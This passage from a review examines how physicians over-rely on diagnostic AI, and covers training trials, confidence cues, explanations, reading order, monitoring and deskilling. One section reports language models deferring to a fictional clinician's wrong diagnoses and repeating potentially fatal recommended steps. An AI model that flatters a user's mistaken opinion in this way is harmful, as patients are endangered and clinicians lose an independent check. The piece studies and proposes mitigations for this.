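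The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6% to 59%. General practitioners, who started lower, improved by 23.7 points and internists by 13.7. The second test took about two minutes longer.

The physicians gained both a course and a chatbot between the two tests, so the study can't separate their effects. Qunaibi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but also write that the improvement is "unlikely to be attributable to AI use alone". They point out that the course taught physicians to double-check their reasoning and consider more diagnoses, and that unguided access to a chatbot had not helped in the American trial. But they chose GPT-4 partly because it was known to do well on medical exam-style questions, and anyone who can copy a multiple-choice question into a chatbot can benefit from that without taking a course.

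They considered a comparison group impractical, because physicians would have little reason to take two long tests without getting the course. A waiting list would have solved that problem. Half of the physicians would have used GPT-4 in the second test before taking the course, and the other half after taking it, so everyone would have gotten the course.

Only 326 of 1,665 eligible physicians (19.6%) finished, and they were probably keener on AI than most. Qunaibi and colleagues argue that the study may therefore underestimate how much a course could change physicians' attitudes generally. It could just as well overestimate the benefit, since enthusiasts may pay more attention to a course and use the chatbot more.

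After the course and the second test, almost three times as many physicians as before believed that AI is right more than 80% of the time, and more were willing to use it with patients. The study did not measure how they responded when GPT-4 was wrong. Greater confidence would be an improvement if they had been too distrustful, but it would make them less safe users if the course had not also improved their ability to catch errors.

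### The missing experiment

A trial that could settle the matter would assign the training itself at random. The groups might look like this.

| Group | Before the test |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | No training until the trial is over |
| General literacy | A course on how AI works, how to use it and why it fails |
| Practice without AI | Practice cases with feedback on the diagnosis |
| Error practice | The same cases with AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and feedback on both the diagnosis and the advice |

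The group that practises without AI is a control, because working through 50 cases with feedback may itself improve diagnosis. If the error-practice group did no better than this group, the benefit would have come from the cases rather than from seeing the AI fail.

Afterwards, every physician would diagnose some new cases without AI, some with correct AI advice and some with wrong AI advice. Researchers could then see whether a course had made physicians better at rejecting wrong advice or only more sceptical of all advice. Some of the wrong advice should involve kinds of error that the course did not cover, since Bahner's students were protected only against the failure they had practised on. Some should also be real errors made by the tool, because planted errors may be easier or harder to notice.

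The researchers should repeat the test several months after the training. Bahner's students took the test in the same session as the training, and Qunaibi's physicians had at most two weeks to complete the whole study. Neither result shows what a radiologist will remember after six months of using a tool that is nearly always right.

The trial also needs to include images, not just vignettes. In a vignette, someone has already found the relevant facts and written them down, so a physician can check the AI's argument against the text. On a scan, the physician has to find the abnormality first, and if the AI fails to mark it, there is no argument to check. A course that teaches physicians to question a chatbot's reasoning may not help them at all with such misses.

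Such a trial would have to be larger than the Pakistani ones, but it could still be feasible. Suppose a course raises physicians' accuracy from 40% to 50% on cases where the AI's advice is wrong, and each physician sees ten such cases. Answers by the same physician tend to resemble each other, which Goh and colleagues allowed for by assuming a correlation between 0.05 and 0.15. With a correlation of 0.1, the trial would need about 75 physicians in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

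Detecting the harm is much harder. If the same course lowered accuracy with right advice from 90% to 88%, that would outweigh the gain for a tool that is right 95% of the time. Researchers would need around 500 physicians in each group to have the same chance of detecting this loss, even if each physician diagnosed 30 cases with right advice. Online recruitment could reach that many, since 1,665 eligible physicians signed up for the course by Qunaibi and colleagues. But four in five of them did not finish that two-week study, and the larger study would need physicians to return months later.

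## What can the design of the tool and the workflow prevent?

A safeguard built into the software reaches every physician on every case, including those who skipped the training. This is one reason device law ranks design above training. But most of these safeguards still work by changing what the physician does. For example, a warning light protects patients only if physicians check more carefully when it turns red and don't start ignoring good advice the rest of the time.

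### Warning about a doubtful answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by the researchers behind the Pakistani trials, tested such a traffic light. In this trial, 72 physicians who had taken a course on language models diagnosed six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of the advice on the current case.

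The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each. Unlike the training trials, this one randomised the safeguard itself, so it is good evidence that the cues helped these physicians with these cases, though the true effect could be small.

The trial's registration explains how the light worked. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself, each produced a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

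- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was higher but short of 100%
- green only if it was 100%

The light therefore gave physicians a second opinion as well as a reminder to check. They may have scored higher by discarding any advice under a red light without examining it. That would still help patients, but the benefit would depend on how well the three models detect errors. The errors in this trial may have been unusually easy to detect because researchers had planted them, so GPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistakes. When it makes a real mistake, it may well rate the answer highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake because they were trained on similar text. The light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis, which could do more harm than having no light.

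A red light can mislead too. If ChatGPT is right 90% of the time and the average confidence in a case is 85%, the light turns red. But if that confidence is calibrated, the advice is still right in 85% of such cases, so a physician who takes red to mean "wrong" will reject a lot of correct advice.

A further trial could use the model's real errors and give one group the light and another only a reminder to check. If the reminder worked just as well, hospitals could add it to any tool without paying for three more models.

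### Explaining the answer

Another idea is to show physicians why the AI reached its answer, so that they can reject answers that rest on bad reasons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 457 clinicians read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that tended to predict heart failure in overweight patients. Some clinicians also saw an image that highlighted what the model had relied on.

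Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* reports the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations tested in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* showed that something was wrong. They highlighted body fat when the model was using it to predict heart failure, and low bone density when the model was relying on that in patients over 80. The clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9 points. They may have treated the highlighted area as a place to look for disease rather than as a reason to question the model.

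Later studies of heat maps have not been much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, does report a benefit, so the type of explanation may matter.

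*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of showing an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition to 153 primary care physicians. Each physician saw the diagnosis either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7 with the written explanation, but the difference between these two gains could easily be due to chance.

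Wrong diagnoses barely lowered the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. That conclusion is doubtful, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. Members of the public had an easier task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole, and were right 70% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could fall further. When the AI was right, the written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the diagnosis alone. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the diagnosis alone. An explanation seems to make any answer more persuasive to people who can't check it.

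Radiologists are better placed to check the AI's advice. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases that included scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
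|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses, with a short case for each | 65% | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw hardly any explanation.

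The group that saw the reasoning also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason. The group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but not when the comparison was limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. With only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, differences in skill could also have contributed. The reasoning was about three times as long as the plain answer, so hospitals would want firmer evidence before asking physicians to read it for every patient.

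The result for the list is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may seem complete, which discourages physicians from thinking of a sixth. The format looks safe because physicians are taught to consider several diagnoses.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations let physicians check a model's answer against outside sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links to its sources in its answers. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then read CORA's answer and judge whether each source supported it. The physicians could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

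The physicians were right to care about the sources. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% when no source did. But a source that seemed to support a wrong answer was very persuasive. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

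| Physician's judgement of the sources | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted | Final answers right | Right if the physician had always copied CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 | 8 of 23 | 101 of 144 | 121 of 144 |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 | 23 of 25 | 40 of 75 | 50 of 75 |

When no source seemed to support CORA, physicians resisted 92% of its wrong answers, compared with 35% when one did. But without that apparent support, they also rejected 33 of its 50 right answers. In both cases, they would have done better to copy CORA. The citations mostly affected how much physicians trusted the tool, and helped them less in telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

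The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed to the overall gain. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a source supported it. Only 48 decisions involved a physician who was initially right and then saw wrong advice, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Who goes first

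A hospital can also require physicians to form an opinion before they see the AI's. This should protect them from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The drawback is that they have to look at the case a second time.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 American physicians on vignettes with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Some saw the AI's analysis first. The others answered alone, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and revised. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% before seeing any AI analysis. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points).

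Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, when the AI went first. When it went second, their scores on these parts improved in 52 cases and fell in 12.

This trial doesn't show that reading first is useless. GPT-4 did well on these vignettes, and anchoring on a good answer helps. Reading first should protect physicians when the AI is wrong, but the researchers did not plant any errors to test this.

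The AI's advice was also less useful when it went second, because it had seen the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of cases, its suggested next steps included all the steps the physician suggested 52% of the time when it went second, compared with 24% when it went first. A better design would have the AI analyse the case before the physician does and hide the result until the physician has answered.

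Xu and colleagues also varied the order and found no clear difference in final accuracy. They report that people did worse with wrong advice when the AI's advice came first, and recommend that physicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a similar proposal in which the AI points out other possibilities after the physician has made a diagnosis. This would use the AI to widen the physician's thinking instead of replacing it, but the study did not test this.

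In a small Chinese study, *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave physicians 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases and a language-model tool called PULSE. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone before seeing PULSE's answer, while three other junior specialists and three residents had it from the start.

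| | Diagnosed alone first | Had PULSE from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 5 | 6 |
| First diagnosis right, range across physicians | 48% to 56% | 45% to 62% |
| Correlation with PULSE's results, range across physicians | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.29 to 0.75 |

Accuracy was similar, but the physicians who had formed their own opinion first ended up closer to PULSE. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a workflow meant to preserve independent judgement. Perhaps a physician who has finished a case and then sees a different answer only has to decide whether to switch, and PULSE was usually more accurate than the physician. But the groups consisted of different people who were not randomly assigned, and eleven physicians are too few to settle the matter.

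Regardless of these results, reading first has the advantage of leaving a record of what the physician thought before seeing the AI. A hospital can use that record to measure how often the AI corrects physicians and how often it misleads them.

### How a physician's opinion misleads the AI

Physicians can also anchor a language model with their own diagnoses. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. Each model answered once on its own and once after seeing a fictional clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the right one. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

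The misleading list reduced how often the models included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o, the model in the first two Pakistani trials, lost 29.8 points, while the most resistant versions of Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings. A hospital that chooses a cheaper, faster setting may therefore unknowingly get a model that is more easily misled by such a list.

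The fictional clinician also recommended harmful next steps, and independent physicians had judged some of them potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones. The average rate across models fell from 32.1% to 5.3% when each model was run 20 times and only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs were kept. This method takes 20 times as much computing, and it can't remove an error that the model makes consistently.

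Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way. The simplest precaution is to ask for the model's opinion before giving one's own. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both opinions before either side sees the other's, but notes that this still needs testing.

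Withholding the physician's opinion from the models loses useful information when the physician is right. An expert's list that included the correct diagnosis made the models include it 20.4 points more often, although some of that increase was copying. A physician can get the benefits of both approaches by asking twice, first without giving an opinion and then with one.

### Withholding unreliable advice

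The software could also withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed this for torn knee ligaments on MRI. They compared clinicians' readings with and without AI to find the range of AI output that was most likely to mislead, and suggested hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports the idea, since uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

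Hiding a tool's low-confidence answers may help less than it seems. The physicians in the earlier example are right 75% of the time alone, 90% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. A tool might have low confidence in a fifth of cases, and be right in 66% of those and 96% of the rest. If the physicians saw all its answers, they would be right in 73% of the low-confidence cases and 88% of the others. Hiding the low-confidence answers would raise the 73% to 75%, which would improve overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

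Hiding the tool's advice when its confidence is low could even do harm, because those cases may also be hard for people. If physicians working alone would be right in only 60% of them, hiding the advice would lower their accuracy in those cases by 13 percentage points. The right cut-off therefore depends on who is reading, and a setting that suits a specialist could be wrong for a trainee.

Selective advice also requires the tool's confidence to be lower when it is likely to be wrong. Senoglu and colleagues trained a medical image model to produce more accurate confidence scores, then compared the scores in pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer had the higher score in 93% of pairs from the easiest set of questions, but in only 51%, about chance, from the hardest set. Selective advice would therefore work worst on the hardest questions, where physicians most need to know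 which answers to distrust.

A cautious tool may also leave many questions unanswered. CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 benchmark questions. If it had answered only those, physicians would have had no help with more than half of the questions.

The screen must also make clear that the tool has withheld its answer, or radiologists may mistake the missing mark for reassurance.

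The "safety net" in the German screening study interrupted radiologists only when they seriously disagreed with the software. The radiologists rejected many of its alerts, which suggests they were not accepting them automatically.

### What monitoring can miss

Hospitals also need to check whether these safeguards keep working. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares the output of imaging tools with radiologists' final reports. It counts a disagreement if, for example, the tool flags a clot and the report describes none, or the other way round. Because the reports already exist, this needs no extra readings. A sudden rise in disagreements, such as after a scanner upgrade, would be good reason to investigate.

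The final report is not an independent standard for judging the AI, because the radiologist has usually seen the AI's output before signing the report. When a radiologist follows the AI's mistake, the output and the report agree, so the case counts as a success.

The earlier lung-clot tool, which misses 120 of 1,000 clots, shows how misleading this can be. The table assumes that radiologists confirm all 880 of the tool's correct flags.

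| Share of the tool's misses that radiologists also overlook | Misses that appear as disagreements | Misses that appear as agreement | Tool's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0 | 88.0% |
| 30% | 84 | 36 | 91.3% |
| 60% | 48 | 72 | 94.8% |
| All | 0 | 120 | 100% |

The tool is the same in every row, but its apparent sensitivity rises as the radiologists become less careful. False flags cause the same problem, because any that a radiologist accepts are recorded as correct findings.

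One remedy is to hide the AI's output on a small random sample of scans until the radiologist records a finding, and then reveal it before the report becomes final. Patients would still benefit from the AI, though the radiologist would spend a few more minutes. The hospital would get an independent reading to compare with the AI's, and could see how often radiologists changed their minds after seeing the output.

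A single hospital would learn little from this. If it scanned 10,000 patients a year for lung clots and 10% had them, a 2% sample would include about 20 patients with clots, and the tool would miss two or three of them. A hundred such hospitals would together find about 240 misses a year, enough to measure what share of the tool's misses radiologists catch when they read without it. The same registry could then compare that share with reviews of scans that radiologists had read with the AI's output in view.

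## Does working with AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

A hospital may find that its radiologists catch fewer of a tool's misses than they did a few years earlier. They may be searching less carefully, or they may have become worse at finding disease because the tool has been doing part of the work. Most of the safeguards described so far depend on physicians being able to recognise the AI's errors, so they would all weaken if physicians lost that ability.

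An experienced radiologist may lose the skill of checking AI through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling. A trainee who has always had AI may never acquire it, which Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls "never-skilling". A trainee may also learn the tool's mistakes. If the software keeps marking the same kind of artefact as a clot and nobody corrects it, the trainee may start to see clots there too, much as the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* came to believe that an ineffective drug worked. This would be especially hard to notice because the trainee and the tool would agree.

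### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. A physician called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the live video. Endoscopists are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

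*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

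| | Before AI | After its introduction, AI off | After its introduction, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the endoscopists found about 6 advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations in both periods.

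Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, which would be a change in effort more than a loss of skill. They point out that such experienced physicians were unlikely to change much in three months for unrelated reasons. By the same argument, it would be surprising if three months of using AI on some days had worn away decades of skill, though a habit of waiting for the AI's marks could form much faster.

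### Other explanations for the fall

The centres' workload changed that winter, as well as their software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

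The two groups of patients may also have differed. The later group included more men (45.4% against 38.0%), which should have raised the detection rate, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The adjustment covers sex and age, though it splits age only into under 60 and 60 or older. It can't correct well for differences in why patients came, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

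The detection rate with AI is another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the endoscopists and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been around 36%, but it was 25.3%. Fewer adenomas among the patients or more hurried examinations would have lowered the rate both with and without AI. If AI had made the endoscopists careless, that could also have lowered both rates, since the software can mark only what the camera shows.

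Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from these figures, which is that a trial will exaggerate the benefit of AI if the physicians in its control group use AI on other days and do worse without it. Wang and Baiocchi described this carry-over problem. AI seems to raise detection by 2.9 points compared with examinations without it in the same months, but to lower it by 3.1 points compared with the months before.

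Chance may also have played a part. The two centres with the highest initial rates fell the most, as expected if they had started with a few lucky months. But chance should then have raised the rates at the other two centres, and those fell too. The decline was also concentrated in a few people. The five female endoscopists' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and their 14 male colleagues' rate from 25.2% to 22.4%. By these figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women so much more, so a few people's unusually high rates before its introduction may explain much of the result.

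The study is therefore good evidence that detection fell at these centres, but weak evidence that AI caused the drop. The journal later printed several letters about it under the same title, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and asked for trials to determine "whether this effect is genuine".

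### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases. The table shows the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

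| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced endoscopists, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a decline slightly smaller than the Polish one remains possible.

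Both studies could also be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. A hospital that keeps its AI is more like the Polish centres. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may be where most of the Polish decline occurred, since advanced adenomas were unaffected. And AI did not help the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it.

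The inexperienced group's results are harder to interpret. Its last phase came on average 17 months after its first, and inexperienced endoscopists might have improved in that time without AI. An unchanged rate could therefore mean that they learned more slowly than they would have without AI, but the study had no comparison group that trained without it. Three of the seven also performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

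*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved even in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed about the same. The study is large, with 53 endoscopists and 4,712 examinations according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), but improvement from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a modest loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* finds the result reassuring but notes that the study had no beginners and that the team included developers of the software. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, which *Reply to Henry and East* mostly attributes to unmeasured differences between the two groups of patients.

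*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI as beginners later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials, which are stronger evidence, but they measure how well trainees do while the AI is on, and a trainee can find more adenomas with its help without learning anything.

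### Radiology and pathology

Findings from colonoscopy may not apply well to other specialties. A growth can cross the screen in a moment, so a doctor whose attention lapses can miss it, whereas a radiologist or pathologist can go back over a still image.

The evidence from radiology mostly concerns physicians' performance when AI is present or expected. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected AI support. This shows that people may search less when they expect help, but it doesn't show that they have lost the ability to search.

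*Augmentation or erosion?* looked across all specialties for studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI and found only the Polish one. But its sources were selected by judgement and did not include the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so the review can't show that no such studies exist in radiology and pathology.

Warnings that AI weakens clinicians' skills are much easier to find than measurements of the effect. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists about the same risk. In *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026), the president of academic delivery at the health system Banner Health warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical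 skills. These people may be right, and some of them see trainees every day, but a survey of fears can't show whether anyone has become worse at reading images.

AI could also improve unaided reading by giving physicians feedback on their own work. Wu suggests that software could go through thousands of a trainee's cases and find patterns in the mistakes, which no single teacher could do. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to give residents feedback on their draft reports. Residents get this feedback after they reach a conclusion, so it should replace less of their practice than an AI mark on the scan does. Researchers could test its value by measuring whether residents later read new scans better with the AI off.

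### Training residents to read without AI

Trainees are most at risk because those who have always had AI can't draw on years of earlier practice without it, as experienced radiologists can. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow wrong suggestions in the Cologne experiment. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Balancing 'Ironclad' Clinical Skills with AI Literacy in Radiology Residency Training* (2026), the radiologist Joseph Cavallo says residents need an "ironclad skill set" as well as a good grasp of AI.

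Wu recommends that trainees interpret a scan before they see the AI's assessment. Trials have not shown that this order makes practising physicians' diagnoses more accurate, but it gives trainees practice in searching the image, committing to an answer and finding out whether it was right. When the trainee and the AI disagree, a teacher or the patient's later results have to settle the question, because a trainee who treats the AI's answer as the correct one will learn its mistakes.

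A trainee who reads the image first can still lean on the AI as a safety net. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend "AI-off" practice, in which trainees do routine work or simulations with the system disabled. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. In another of the letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov call for AI-off sessions and structured tests of competence for trainee endoscopists. They are particularly concerned about serrated polyps, which can also lead to cancer. AI does less to help find these polyps, so an endoscopist who waits for its marks may miss them.

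If the AI helps patients, turning it off deprives them of that benefit. A residency programme could reduce this loss by using old scans with known diagnoses, or by having a supervisor check the AI's output before the report becomes final.

Old scans are also the only practical way to test individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one radiologist's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a hospital would need about 200 scans with the disease for the first test and another 200 for the second. The median radiologist in the lung-clot study would need around 30 years of ordinary work to read 200 scans with clots. Even with old scans, 400 positive cases are a lot, so most programmes would do better to test residents as a group.

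### Filling gaps in experience

Residents also need to see enough different diseases. They learn mainly from whichever patients arrive during their shifts, so a resident can finish a rotation without seeing an important but uncommon condition.

In a 2026 study led by NYU Langone Health, researchers used AI to track which conditions radiology residents saw each day and to choose teaching cases that filled the gaps. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026) reports that the AI was more than 90% accurate in identifying the gaps and suggesting the conditions each resident needed to see. The residents saw a wider range of disease without seeing fewer real patients.

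*Using AI to Increase Residents' Exposure to Important Pathologies* (McKee, 2024) describes earlier work at NYU Langone that did this for bone, joint and muscle imaging. Radiologists listed 140 important conditions, ranked them by priority for each year of training, and assembled 2,885 teaching cases. GPT-4 sorted by condition the cases each resident had already seen, and an algorithm then picked three extra cases a day. Compared with 56 earlier rotations without the extra cases, the number of different important conditions seen per resident roughly doubled in the first and third years of radiology training and rose by 65% in the second.

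These increases were almost guaranteed, because the algorithm chose cases of conditions the resident had not seen enough of, and three cases a day come to about 60 in a four-week rotation. Exposure is useful, but the figures don't show that the residents became better at diagnosis. Showing that would require a test on new scans and a comparison group that received the same number of cases chosen at random.

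Still, this use of AI doesn't take any reading away from the resident. Noting in the record whether the AI was on could also help prevent never-skilling. A simple count would treat a resident who has seen ten clots under an orange alert the same as one who found ten alone, even though the first has had less practice at finding clots.

### Skills that physicians can afford to lose

Medicine has given up skills before. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that 15 to 20 years later they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of the complications. Similarly, Wu notes that CT and MRI made some skills for reading conventional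 X-rays less important.

Van de Sande and colleagues apply this argument to the Polish result, which they describe as "skill reallocation". They argue that endoscopists who no longer have to watch every frame for growths can focus more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about any they find. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

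That exception matters a great deal for imaging AI. Chehade's surgeons could give up the old skill because the new technology replaced it both in the operation and in the rescue when an operation went wrong. When a classifier misses a clot, a radiologist has to find it, using the skill that working with the classifier may have weakened.

The argument holds only if the tool is so reliable that nobody needs to catch its errors. If a tool misses 120 of 1,000 clots and radiologists find 80% of those, 24 patients go untreated. If the radiologists' skill declines and they find only 40%, 72 do. With a tool that missed only 5 clots, the same decline would raise the number of untreated patients from 1 to 3, and a hospital might reasonably accept that in exchange for time spent on other diseases.

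Even such a tool would replace only the skill of finding clots. The radiologist would still have to find any tumour in the same scan, because the tool doesn't report tumours, and might later work at a hospital without the tool. Some physicians would also have to keep the skill of finding clots, because a scanner upgrade or a change in patients can make a reliable tool unreliable. If no biopsy or later result settles the diagnosis, a hospital can detect this change only by comparing the tool's results with those of physicians who can still read the scan without it.

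## Should a physician decide every case, and who answers for errors?

Even a hospital with an excellent tool needs some physicians who can read scans without it, but that doesn't mean a physician has to read every scan. Almost all the tools described so far leave the decision to a physician, but a few products now issue results that no physician checks. Regulators in the United States and Europe have let these products onto the market.

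### What a physician adds

A patient can be seriously ill and have a normal chest X-ray. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A classifier that receives only the image does not have this history, and its correct report of "normal" might end the investigation. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists became more accurate when they saw the clinical history, but not when they saw the AI's predictions.

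Developers can narrow this gap by giving the software more information. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the plan for a study of prostate MRI, describes adding clinical information to an image-only model while keeping that model fixed, which should show how much the information helps. But a physician can also phone and ask about facts that nobody has recorded, which software can't use.

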